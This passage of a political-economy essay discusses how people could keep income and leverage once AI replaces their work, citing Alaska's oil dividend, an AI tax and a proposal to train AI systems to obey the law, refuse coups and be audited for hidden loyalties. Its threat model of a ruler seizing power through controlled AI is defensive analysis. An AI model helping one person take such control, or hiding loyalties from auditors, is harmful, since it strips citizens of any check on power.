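People could also keep an income if they owned part of the machines. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, and the payments do not depend on whether anyone in the state has a job. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022. Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Residents could at least vote against the governor, and he dropped his re-election campaign in 2018 when he was well behind.

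Private shares would be harder to cut in this way, but they are valuable only while somebody enforces the owner's rights. If one person controlled the machines that enforced the law, he could cancel everyone else's shares, and the other shareholders would have no court or army to turn to. Yarvin never solved this problem for his sovereign corporation.

*Position* argues that governments should pass a tax on AI soon, before they lose their reason to look after citizens. The timing makes sense because people can bargain for more while others still need their work and votes. But a tax on AI would also give the government a large income that did not depend on its citizens, much as oil does. The commitment problem would therefore remain, since a later government could keep the tax and stop the payments to citizens, who would no longer have any revenue to withhold.

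AI might also help hold rulers to their promises. William III kept his partly because Parliament could cut off his money. A future ruler might keep his because the AI systems running his army would refuse illegal orders from anyone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable ones. Unlike Olson's bandit, such systems would protect people even if those people produced nothing. But somebody has to install these limits before any one person can remove them, and a ruler who already controls the machines has little reason to agree to them.
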